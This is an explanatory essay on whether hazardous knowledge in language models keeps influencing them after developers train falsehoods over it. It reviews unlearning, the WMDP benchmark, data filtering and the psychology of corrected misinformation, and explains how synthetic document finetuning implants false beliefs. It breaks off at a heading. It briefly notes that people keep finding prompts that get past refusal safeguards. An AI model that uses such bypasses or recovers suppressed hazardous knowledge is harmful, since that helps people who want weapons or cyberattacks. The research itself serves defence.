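# Does hazardous knowledge still influence a language model after falsehoods are trained over it?

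## Overwriting hazardous knowledge and what could remain of it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and in the process it picks up facts, some of which could help a person do serious harm. One proposed remedy is overwriting, in which developers train the model further on a false claim about the dangerous topic so that it gives the false version instead of the true one.

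The original fact is the true claim that the model learned first, and the implanted falsehood is the false claim that developers train into the model to replace it. This training may not remove the original fact. People who accept a correction often keep reasoning from the misinformation it corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Similarly, an overwritten model might keep using the original fact after learning the falsehood. Residual influence is any effect that the original fact still has on the model's answers, reasoning or actions.

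### How a model comes to hold a fact

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the word that does follow slightly more probable. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the network turns input into output. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, so any knowledge the model has before it receives a prompt must be stored in them. Activations are the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular text, and they change with every word.

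*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes a gradual process in which each encounter with a fact raises its probability a little, and the gain then fades as training moves on to other text. The instruction to bake cakes at 350°F appears in thousands of recipes, so training reinforces it repeatedly. A detail from one obscure page mostly fades, which would explain why models are poor at rare facts. Pretraining may therefore have fixed some original facts much more firmly than others.

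Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, review evidence that when a language model recalls a fact, information about the subject of the sentence is strongest in the early layers, while the position of the last word becomes important in the middle and late layers.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. It changes weights too, but perhaps not very deeply. Atil and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Du and colleagues that the places where a model stores facts stay largely the same through fine-tuning, while the internal pattern associated with refusing changes substantially. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an older result by Jain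 and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of abilities the model still has. If overwriting also produces only a wrapper, the original fact should be easy to find. But neither result is about models trained on thousands of documents asserting a falsehood, so we need separate evidence on whether overwriting leaves the original fact in place.

### Hazardous knowledge and its stand-ins

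Hazardous knowledge mostly means information that would help someone develop biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Researchers can't responsibly publish a test made of such information, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used proxy questions (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). They divide knowledge into three levels: general science, which a model should keep; expert knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of dangerous information; and information that is dangerous in itself. The questions test only the middle level. The paper reports 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions, written by academics and technical consultants at a cost of over $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

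They take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack. A high score is weaker evidence of the ability to help, because a model can know the relevant facts and still be unable to combine them. Atil and colleagues (2026) still treat WMDP as the standard dataset for removing hazardous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the benchmark's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Even without these shortcuts, a multiple-choice score only measures how often a model picks the right answer, so a model that has lost the original fact can score as low as one that has learned a falsehood over it.

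### Why give a wrong answer instead of none

Developers usually fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) make the standard criticism that people keep finding prompts that get past this safeguard.

Developers could instead keep the dangerous text out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out such biology documents and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as many steps as earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering took under 1% of the training compute. But it has to happen before pretraining, and Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to repeat pretraining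 just to filter the data. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that a user pastes into the conversation.

Unlearning covers any method meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model or make it inaccessible. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the unwanted text. Building that model for comparison is normally too expensive, so in practice the goal is for the model to lose the target knowledge and keep everything else. Some methods lower the probability of the unwanted text, some scramble the activations it produces, and others train the model on substitute answers.

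An unlearned model, though, tends to reveal that something is missing. It declines, answers that it has no information, or produces nonsense, so the person asking knows to look elsewhere. The case for overwriting is that someone who gets past an overwritten model's refusals receives a fluent wrong answer instead, and might act on it without noticing. This advantage is largest against people who can't check the answer, and it depends on the model stating the falsehood consistently. If the model gives one temperature in its answer and another in the recipe that follows, even a novice may notice.

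Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that training a model on false or irrelevant information isn't unlearning, because it adds knowledge and removes none. They describe a model's knowledge as a graph of links between people, places and dates. In this picture, a new false link leaves the true one in place and moves probability from the true answer to a few distractors. A model that had lost the fact would spread probability across all the possible answers or answer that it doesn't know. By that standard, overwriting fails even when it works as intended, because its aim is a confident wrong answer. The graph is only an illustration, however, and doesn't show whether the true link survives in a real model.

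O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on machine-written misinformation, expecting more protection, but found no compelling evidence that it helped.

### Three ways for 350°F to survive

"The original fact remains" can mean at least three things, which a harmless example helps distinguish. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned models on many synthetic documents (texts written by another model) that treat 450°F as the standard temperature for baking a cake, instead of the usual 350°F. Suppose that such a model still retains 350°F in some form.

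The model might still state the original fact outright. For example, it might answer 450°F when asked how hot the oven should be, but correct that figure to 350°F when asked to find the mistakes in a recipe. Slocum and colleagues saw this split with a less believable falsehood, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that asserted it. The form of the question can matter as much as the topic. Sun and colleagues expect a model trained on false facts about Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau, to answer Berlin when asked where he was born, but still pick Rantzau from a list.

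The second possibility is harder to detect, and it is the closest to what happens in people. The model states 450°F every time, but some of its inferences still rely on 350°F. For example, it might set the cake mode to 350°F when writing the control program for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's yearly maintenance bill by assuming that the ovens last as long as they would at the lower temperature. Slocum and colleagues built tests of this kind, some of them several inferential steps from the temperature itself, because a model can repeat a claim without using it.

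O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured that gap. They trained small models on invented facts, most of which conflicted with what the models already knew, and graded the answers in two ways. The lenient grade accepted any answer that contained the new fact, while the strict grade required the right conclusion from it. When the models were trained repeatedly on one sentence, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict scores. When they were trained on varied examples of the same fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

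A gap like that doesn't show that the original fact still influences the model. A model that fails to reason from 450°F may be reasoning from 350°F, or it may just be reasoning badly. To tell these apart, a test needs questions where relying on the original fact would lead to one particular answer and general confusion would lead to another.

Finally, the original fact might have no visible effect but still be recoverable. The model answers 450°F, the oven program and the maintenance bill are consistent with that, and no conversation gets it to say 350°F. But the weights still contain the information, and some further training would bring it back.

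Deeb and Roger define exactly what it would take for unlearning to remove a fact. Their definition applies to a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning process, then the process has removed the fact only if I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The weights after unlearning should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the true answer had been 1949. In the cake example, nobody should be able to tell an overwritten model from our world apart from one from a world where cakes bake at 375°F. This is a very strict criterion, and it concerns the model's weights rather than its answers in ordinary use. Deeb and Roger included training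 on incorrect answers among the methods they tested, and concluded that most of the information was hidden rather than removed.

Evidence that knowledge survives in one way is weak evidence that it survives in the others. O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into a model one after another. They then examined the facts from the repeated-sentence training for which the model now failed every question. Training had raised the probability of the sentence stating each fact, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. So a fact can disappear from a model's answers while much of its trace remains. But fine-tuning had put these facts in, and O'Neill and colleagues note that they didn't show the facts to be recoverable. A trace in the weights also doesn't show that the model uses it for other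 tasks, such as planning a bakery's budget.

Truth probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations and predict whether a statement is true, don't settle the matter either. Deeb and Roger point out that such probes can miss information present in the weights. Probes do poorly on models treated with one well-known unlearning method, yet the right prompts still get the knowledge out. Probes can also suggest that a model disbelieves a falsehood when it doesn't. Slocum and colleagues could tell most implanted falsehoods from true statements by their activations, but warn that the classifier may have picked up on words of surprise, which were more common in their synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

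### What it means for a model to "believe" something

Researchers often describe an overwritten model as believing the falsehood, meaning that it behaves consistently with the falsehood across many contexts. Belief in this sense comes in degrees. In the cake example, a model that answers 450°F but programs the oven for 350°F only partly believes the falsehood. It would fully believe it if its behaviour fit 450°F in every context, even if 350°F could still be recovered from its weights.

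There are several reasons to hedge claims about what a model believes. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a simple question-answering model doesn't, properly speaking, have beliefs, since its basic function is to generate likely continuations of text. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers "quasi-beliefs", a term that lets people discuss a model's behaviour without first deciding whether it has a mind. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises the possibility that, even if models have degrees of confidence, current techniques generally measure them wrongly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that something inside a model should meet before it counts as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

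Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the word "belief" helps predict what a model will do, leaving aside whether models have minds. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. These results are decent support for the working sense of "belief", at least in capable models, though Smolin and Wilder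 grant that a sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that the models believe anything. They also didn't study implanted falsehoods, where pretraining and later training conflict and a single number might not be enough.

One of their side results is a problem for anyone testing an overwritten model. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which round preceded them. Two runs of the same model can end up with different beliefs about the same question, so a single confident answer of "450°F" is weak evidence of how the model will answer next time.

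## How corrected misinformation keeps influencing people

A person can repeat a correction accurately and still reason as though they had never read it. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1980s. Their standard experiment is a good starting point for testing language models that have had falsehoods trained over hazardous knowledge, because it measures what people remember about a correction separately from what they infer.

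### The warehouse fire

In 1988 the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire, including one that a later report corrected. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, adapted the reports into a booklet of 13 short messages, which 64 undergraduates read at their own pace without turning back. In two of the three groups, students read in message 5 that a storage closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. In a later message, a police investigator reported that the closet had been empty before the fire. One group read this correction in message 6 and the other in message 12. The third group read from the start that the closet was empty, and never read about the paint and gas.

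The students then wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts from the reports. Another ten required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse a claim. Two final questions checked whether the students had noticed a correction. A coder who didn't know which booklet each student had read counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas, for example by blaming careless storage.

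Everyone who read the late correction remembered it, as did 91% of those who read the immediate one. Students in the late group still referred to the paint and gas an average of 2.7 times as if they had been there, and students in the immediate group did so 3.5 times, compared with 1.0 for the group that had never read about them. Leaving out the few students who had forgotten the correction didn't change the pattern of inferences.

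Johnson and Seifert varied when the correction appeared to test an older idea, that people draw conclusions from misinformation before it is corrected and then can't find them all. Students who read the correction immediately after the misinformation had almost no time to draw such conclusions, yet they relied on the misinformation as much as students who read the correction later. They must have used the misinformation after learning that it was false.

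That experiment had no group that read about the paint and gas without a correction. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, added one. They also added a group that learned, after the correction, about suspicious gasoline-soaked rags at the scene, which were another possible cause. The table gives the average counts for the 81 students.

| What the group read | Inferences from paint and gas | Inferences from arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
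|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| No paint or gas, only signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The plain correction had almost no effect, although 95% of the students who read it recalled it. Adding the signs of arson closed about three quarters of the gap between the uncorrected group and the group that never read about the paint and gas. But students given the arson explanation still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as the other students who had read about them. Some of these inferences are guesswork. The group that never read about the paint and gas still scored 2.10, since someone who knows only that a warehouse burned down can suspect carelessness.

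Another experiment in the same paper shows that a direct question can miss the effect. Across its three groups, 64.5% of the students referred to the paint and gas at least once without disputing them. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what caused the fire, only 13.1% blamed those materials. Later researchers usually cite their longer article that followed, *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994).

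### How large the effect is

Effect sizes let researchers compare experiments that use different questionnaires. The usual measure, d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Corrections had a large effect (d between 1.14 and 1.33), but the misinformation still had a large influence afterward (d between 0.75 and 1.06). This remaining influence was stronger when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the misinformation. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) cites this meta-analysis and a later one by Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) as evidence that people typically keep agreeing with information after it is retracted.

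How much a correction helps seems to depend a lot on the material. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, report an effect of only 0.39 for corrections in their own meta-analysis (95% CI 0.28 to 0.50). A claim about a fictional fire may be easier to correct than a claim about science, because people have not held the belief for years.

### What weakens it

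*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) compared the main remedies in one experiment. In it, 125 psychology students read 14 statements about a minibus accident. In the fourth, police described the passengers as elderly people returning to a nursing home. Ecker and colleagues then counted how many of the 20 questionnaire answers relied on the passengers being old. For example, a student might write that the passengers had trouble getting out because they were frail.

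Students who read no retraction gave 5.06 such answers on average. With a plain retraction, in which police stated that the passengers weren't elderly, the average was 4.04, a drop that could be due to chance. When the police added that the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party, the average fell to 2.22. Another group read only the plain retraction, but first read a warning that described the continued influence effect in detail and gave two examples, and they averaged 2.12. A vaguer warning, that news outlets don't always double-check facts, was less effective, with an average of 3.36.

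In a second experiment, Ecker and colleagues combined the detailed warning with the hockey players, which reduced the average to 1.04, but 17 of the 42 students in this group still relied on the passengers' age at least once. Students who had read from the start that the passengers were young never did, so the remaining references in this story can't be guesses.

Ecker and colleagues list many other remedies that had already failed, including clearer wording, repeating the retraction, telling people to read carefully, and placing the retraction right after the misinformation. Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) report in *Vaccination against misinformation* that repeating the retraction does seem to help when people have also met the misinformation several times.

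Explaining where the misinformation came from doesn't seem to help much either. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, presented the warehouse reports to 365 people as a series of tweets. Some participants learned that the claim about the paint and gas was a lie, others that it was an honest mistake, and others only that it was false. All three corrections reduced references to the misinformation, and they found no evidence that any one worked better than the others. Explaining why the claim is wrong may help more. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) concludes that corrections work best when they include detailed reasons why a claim is false.

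Inoculation prepares people for misinformation by warning them that someone may try to mislead them and showing them how to refute the arguments they are likely to meet. In a study by Buczel and colleagues, inoculated participants relied less on the misinformation, but only when the correction came from a source that was both trustworthy and expert. However, *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that correcting people afterwards generally worked better than preparing them beforehand.

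### Where the evidence is weaker

Most of these experiments use open questions, which participants answer in their own words, so the counts depend on what the coders accept. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, counted an answer that blamed exploding gas cylinders but not one that blamed flammable things in the shop, because the second didn't name the gas, the paint or the closet.

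Closed questions, where people choose or rate a given answer, avoid that problem, but their options have to repeat the misinformation. Connor Desai and Reimers point out that this could distort the results in either direction. Repeated claims feel more familiar and therefore truer, but corrections that repeat the misinformation work better than corrections that avoid it.

Connor Desai and Reimers ran the warehouse experiment online with 78 people and open questions. A plain correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas, but their data couldn't show whether adding the arson explanation reduced them further. In Johnson and Seifert's experiment, a plain correction had hardly any effect. Ecker and colleagues had already noticed that plain corrections work in some studies and fail in others, but they didn't know why.

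The effect is also unreliable when the misinformation concerns a person's character. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 mostly mundane statements about a man called John, including a damning one that a later statement retracted. The damning statement was that John had an affair with his best friend's wife in the first experiment, kicked his dog in the head in the second, and cut down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree in the third.

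Mickelberg and colleagues found a reliable effect after retraction for the claim about the kicked dog, but not for the claims about the affair and the tree. Participants who read the dog claim and its retraction scored 0.49 points higher on a seven-point measure of reliance on the claim than people who had never read it. Without a retraction, the difference was 4.22 points. The pooled estimate for inferences across the three experiments was inconclusive, at 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.52). So the effect on impressions of people might be zero, or too small for experiments of this size to detect consistently.

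Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found a much more dependable effect. They showed participants mock social media posts about many fictional politicians. Some posts accused a candidate of misconduct, and follow-up posts refuted some of these accusations. Participants rated candidates lower after a refuted accusation than after no accusation at all, with d around 0.5 immediately after reading and 0.27 two days later. Perhaps people find misconduct more believable in a politician than in John. But each participant in this study also rated many candidates, which makes small differences easier to detect.

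### Why it happens

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event as they read about it, and a retraction leaves a gap in that model. The paint and gas explain the explosions, the fumes and the intensity of the fire. Without them, the reader has no cause for the fire, and many readers would rather keep a discredited cause than have none.

The arson result supports this explanation, as does another comparison in Johnson and Seifert's 1993 paper. One group read that the paint and gas were in a shop across the street, where they couldn't easily have caused the fire. Although 80% of these students remembered what the shop sold, they drew an average of only 1.13 inferences from paint and gas, compared with 3.40 in the group that read about the closet and then a correction. Remembering the materials therefore doesn't by itself account for the corrected group's inferences. The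 gap explanation might also account for the weak results with John, because a list of unrelated facts about a man still makes sense when one is removed. But Mickelberg and colleagues had included a statement that the misinformation would explain, such as a visit to a marriage therapist, and this didn't reliably restore the effect.

The gap in the story can't be the whole explanation. Some students who knew about the arson or the hockey players still used the old story, even though they had a complete new one. The detailed warning worked about as well as telling students about the hockey players, although it filled no gap.

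The effect of warnings is easier to explain if the problem lies in retrieval. On this account, people store both the misinformation and its correction. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, but remembering that the claim about them was retracted takes effort, which people don't always make. A warning prompts them to check whether what came to mind was retracted.

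Forgetting the correction may not explain why misinformation keeps influencing people. Cohen and colleagues still found lower ratings when they looked only at cases where participants later recognised every post correctly, including the refutation. This isn't decisive, because someone can recognise a refutation on a memory test without having thought of it while rating the candidate. But the effect was strongest on the ratings participants gave immediately after reading the refutation, when they were least likely to have forgotten it.

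A third explanation, failure of integration, is that the problem occurs earlier, when the person reads the correction. In this account, the reader stores the correction in memory but never connects it to the misinformation or revises what followed from it. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* summarises a theory of this kind in which everything a person reads stays in memory. New information can compete with old information only after both are active together and the reader has integrated them. That would explain why corrections work better when they repeat the misinformation. Many psychologists combine this explanation with the gap explanation, since a gap is one reason why revision might fail.

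Hey and colleagues tested integration against retrieval with 435 people. Participants read that dead fish had shut down a waterworks and that a company had dumped toxic chemicals in the water, then read a retraction. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Half of the participants learned the source before reading each statement. The other half learned it afterwards, but well before making their final judgments. If people sort out the conflict when they make a judgment, as the retrieval account holds, the source's credibility should matter in both groups, but it mattered only for those who learned the source first.

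Participants' views of the event just after the retraction also predicted how much they agreed with the misinformation later, with a correlation of 0.57. However, the two measures partly overlap, because Hey and colleagues measured the earlier views with questions that participants could answer using the misinformation. The timing result is therefore better evidence that something happens during reading that people don't later undo.

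Other evidence favours retrieval. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker, 2022) tested whether reading the correction in a different room from the misinformation strengthens the effect. Moving to a new room makes people treat what follows as a separate event, so if integration matters, the move should make the correction harder to connect with the misinformation and the effect stronger. With 112 students in real rooms, the move made no difference. In a second experiment with virtual rooms, it weakened the effect, perhaps because the change of scene made the correction easier to recall. The paper also describes two brain-imaging studies that disagree about when the relevant activity occurs. One found it when people read the retraction, and the other when they tried to remember it.

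Some participants may also have good reasons to doubt the correction. They read that a closet held paint and gas, then that it didn't, and nobody tells them why the later report is more reliable. Buczel and colleagues cite an argument by Connor Desai and others that relying on the misinformation can be rational if its source seems more reliable than the source of the retraction. Buczel and colleagues also describe experiments in which retractions from trustworthy sources worked, while retractions from sources that were only expert didn't.

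The evidence for distrust as an explanation is mixed, though. Cohen and colleagues cite work in which the effect was notably larger among people who said they didn't believe the retraction. By contrast, when Ecker and colleagues asked students whether they believed the correction, the seven who doubted it relied on the misinformation 1.29 times on average, and the ten who believed it 1.30 times. Those groups are tiny, but the result fits what Ecker told Scientific American for *Lingering Lies*, that the effect persists even in people who "understand, remember and believe the retractions". In the study by Connor Desai and Reimers, telling people that the original claim was a lie made no measurable difference, even though it should have given them a good reason to drop it.

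None of these explanations excludes the others, and I doubt that any one of them covers all the results.

### The roles reverse in a model

In an overwritten model, the original fact corresponds to the misinformation, because the model learned it first, and the implanted falsehood corresponds to the correction. But people in these experiments move from a false claim to a true one, while developers try to move the model in the opposite direction.

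Outside the laboratory, someone who doubts a correction can think harder, check sources or learn more, and will tend to find more support for the correction because it is true. When developers have trained a model to give 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake, those same activities favour the original figure of 350°F. That figure fits with baking times, the way sugar browns, descriptions of burnt cakes and thousands of other things the model learned in pretraining, which the developers have left alone.

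The amount of evidence also differs greatly. A participant reads about the paint and gas once, a few minutes before the questionnaire, and usually reads one correction. A model may have been trained on the original fact thousands of times, and developers may then train it on thousands of documents that contradict the fact. We therefore can't predict how much residual influence to expect from the human experiments, though they are useful for deciding where to look for it and how to measure it.

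Johnson and Seifert's conditions translate fairly directly to language models. The overwritten model corresponds to the group that read a correction with a replacement, and the same model before overwriting corresponds to the group that read no correction. A model that never learned the original fact but had the same training on the falsehood corresponds to the group that never read about the paint and gas.

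Without that last comparison, it is hard to interpret a model that tells the user to bake at 450°F and then programs the oven for 350°F. The model might have kept the original fact, or it might have inferred from what it knows about sugar and burning that 450°F is too hot. A model that had never been trained on the 350°F figure might make the same inference. Participants can't infer the contents of a fictional closet from general knowledge, although they can guess that someone was careless. Filtering the fact out of the pretraining data would in principle produce the comparison model, but it would be hard to find every trace of a well-known fact.

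The gap between 64.5% and 13.1% in Johnson and Seifert's experiment suggests a risk in evaluating models with direct questions. If models behave at all like people here, asking for the baking temperature will miss most of the remaining influence, and questions that depend on the temperature without mentioning it will detect more. Researchers can also repeat the human experiment by putting a claim and its retraction in a model's prompt, but this tests how the model handles text in its prompt, whereas overwriting changes its weights.

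### What each explanation predicts for an overwritten model

No one designed these explanations for language models, so the predictions below are extrapolations. They differ enough to test.

Overwriting supplies a replacement for the original fact, so it is more like the arson version of the story than the plain correction. If misinformation persists because a plain correction leaves a gap, the original fact should have little residual influence wherever the falsehood can take its place. For example, 450°F works well as a number to set on a dial, but less well in an explanation of why a sponge cake takes half an hour and comes out soft, so the model should fall back on 350°F there. An isolated fact should also be easier to overwrite than one that many other facts depend on. Training a model only to deny the original fact, without supplying a replacement, should leave more residual influence.

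**Retrieval.** If the two claims compete whenever the model answers, the wording of the prompt should often determine which one it gives. A prompt that resembles an old family recipe is close to the pretraining text, so it should favour 350°F, while one that resembles the developers' documents should favour 450°F. Residual influence should be strongest for facts that were common in pretraining, since frequency may affect a model roughly as familiarity affects a person. A reminder to rely on the newer information should reduce this influence, as the detailed warning did for the students.

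If the older knowledge keeps its influence because of failed integration, rewording the question shouldn't matter much. The influence should depend on which consequences of the falsehood the model learned during training. The model might use the false temperature, 450°F, in every recipe and still estimate a bakery's maintenance costs as if the ovens ran at 350°F, however the user phrases the question. Training documents that work through such consequences should reduce this influence. Documents that discuss both temperatures and explain the conflict should do better than documents that mention only the new one, because corrections that repeat the misinformation work better in people. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples helped small models reason from new facts, which fits this account, but they didn't show that the models' remaining errors came from older knowledge.

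**Distrust.** Pretraining may teach a model to give more weight to some kinds of text than others, and to claims that fit with what else it has learned, though it can't be suspicious of a blogger the way a person can. The original knowledge should then keep more influence when the falsehood trained over it is implausible. Documents written like textbooks should reduce that influence more than documents written like forum posts. If Hey and colleagues' timing result carries over to models, these signs of credibility have to be present during training, and vouching for the falsehood later in a prompt should have little effect.

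The distrust account also predicts that the original fact will keep some influence even if the model retrieves the falsehood every time and has learned all its consequences. A model that knows more about baking, or has more time to reason, would have more grounds for rejecting 450°F. The retrieval account is less clear about extra reasoning, which could give the model more chances to recall either the developers' documents or the recipes it learned from first. In people, careful thought mostly helps the correction, but it might help an overwritten model recall the fact that developers wanted to replace.

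## How training on synthetic documents implants a falsehood

The usual way to overwrite a fact is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the kind of training that produced the 450°F cake models. Wang, Griffin and colleagues described the method in April 2025 in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, building on two earlier projects that had used synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues refined it that October. The documents don't have to be false. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of training in *Model Spec Midtraining* to teach models the written principles that developers wanted them to follow.

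### Writing the documents

Developers start with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the false claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and some of the claim's consequences, because a single sentence would leave too much open. A sentence saying that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, doesn't settle whether a year on Earth still lasts as long. In the cake example, Slocum and colleagues' description also includes advice to use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

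A language model condenses this description into key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles or academic papers. It then generates more specific ideas for each type and writes several full documents for each idea. A fact about oven temperature might appear in a cookery-school handout, an oven manual and a newspaper column.

Finally, the model critiques and rewrites each document, which removes leftover placeholders, such as an unfilled name, and stray statements of the original fact. Wang and colleagues first reported that this revision made models believe the falsehoods much more strongly. In a correction added on 20 June 2025, they reported that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted that context. With the bug fixed, revision helped less, and their other results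 didn't change. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision helped, while a second made no difference or slightly weakened belief.

Both teams usually generated about 40,000 documents per falsehood. In the later study, the documents averaged about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), which comes to about 20 million per falsehood. Generating them cost about $80 per falsehood with one model and $16 with a cheaper one.

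### The training loss

Slocum and colleagues add 40,000 ordinary web pages to the synthetic documents and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic one. Without these steps, the model tends to bring up the falsehood where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on false claims about a drug for motor neurone disease might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in health policy. The model learns to associate the synthetic text with the tag, so it is less likely to produce such text when the tag is absent.

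The training then works as it does in pretraining. For each document, it lowers this loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. The sum leaves out the tag, so the model doesn't learn to write it. Lowering the loss makes the text of the documents more probable.

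Suppose a document contains the instruction "Preheat the oven to 450°F", and the model initially gives "450" a probability of 5% and "350" a probability of 60% as the next token after "to". The token "450" then adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. If training raises its probability to 90%, it adds only about 0.1. The probability of "350" isn't part of this calculation, and it falls only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens have to add up to 1.

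The gradient, which determines how training changes the model, shows how limited this effect is. A model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. When the next token in the document is "450", the derivative of the loss with respect to the score for "350" is the probability of "350". Training therefore lowers that score strongly at first, then less as the probability approaches zero. Once the model reliably continues this kind of text with "450", the gradient is too small to change much about how the model represents 350°F.

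The loss also has no term for contexts that the documents don't cover. The original fact becomes less probable in an old family recipe, for example, only if the training generalises. Some of the added web pages may even be recipes that give 350°F, which would make the original fact more probable. Unlike some unlearning methods, SDF has no term that directly lowers the probability of the unwanted text.

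Changing the weights to favour 450°F could damage whatever produced 350°F, because the model uses the same weights for many things. But the model can also reach a low loss without this damage, so only experiments can show how much of the original fact is left.

Most of these experiments also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the weight matrices and leaves the original matrices unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that training all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B implanted implausible falsehoods more strongly than LoRA did. But Slocum and colleagues got strong belief from even the smallest possible add-on, of rank one, when they trained on the documents ten times instead of once.

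### Four measures of belief

Wang and colleagues wrote a second universe context that described the real world, and used both contexts to build four tests of whether training had implanted a falsehood.

In MCQ Knowledge, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the falsehood. One of the four options fits the falsehood, but the others may not include the original fact. In MCQ Distinguish, the model chooses between the original fact and the falsehood. In Open-Ended Belief, the model answers a question in its own words, and another model judges which version the answer fits. In Generative Distinguish, the hardest test, the model receives full descriptions of both versions and has to reason about which is more likely to be true. Slocum and colleagues kept this test but renamed it Context Comparison.

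The tests differ in whether they alert the model that something might be false and whether they let it reason before answering. Generative Distinguish does both. Wang and colleagues expect both conditions to hold in realistic use, where a model working on a long task may come across evidence for the original fact and think about it.

Untrained models scored above the 25% expected from guessing on MCQ Knowledge because the wording of a question sometimes gives away the answer. On open-ended questions about recent events, untrained models declined to answer about half the time and trained models about a fifth of the time. The scores exclude these refusals. MCQ Knowledge also can't show that the original fact is gone, since that fact may not be among the answer options.

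*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the more general objection that finding out whether SDF has worked is essentially the same problem as finding out what an ordinary model believes. Training a model on a falsehood is therefore not enough to show that the model believes it.

### Which falsehoods take hold

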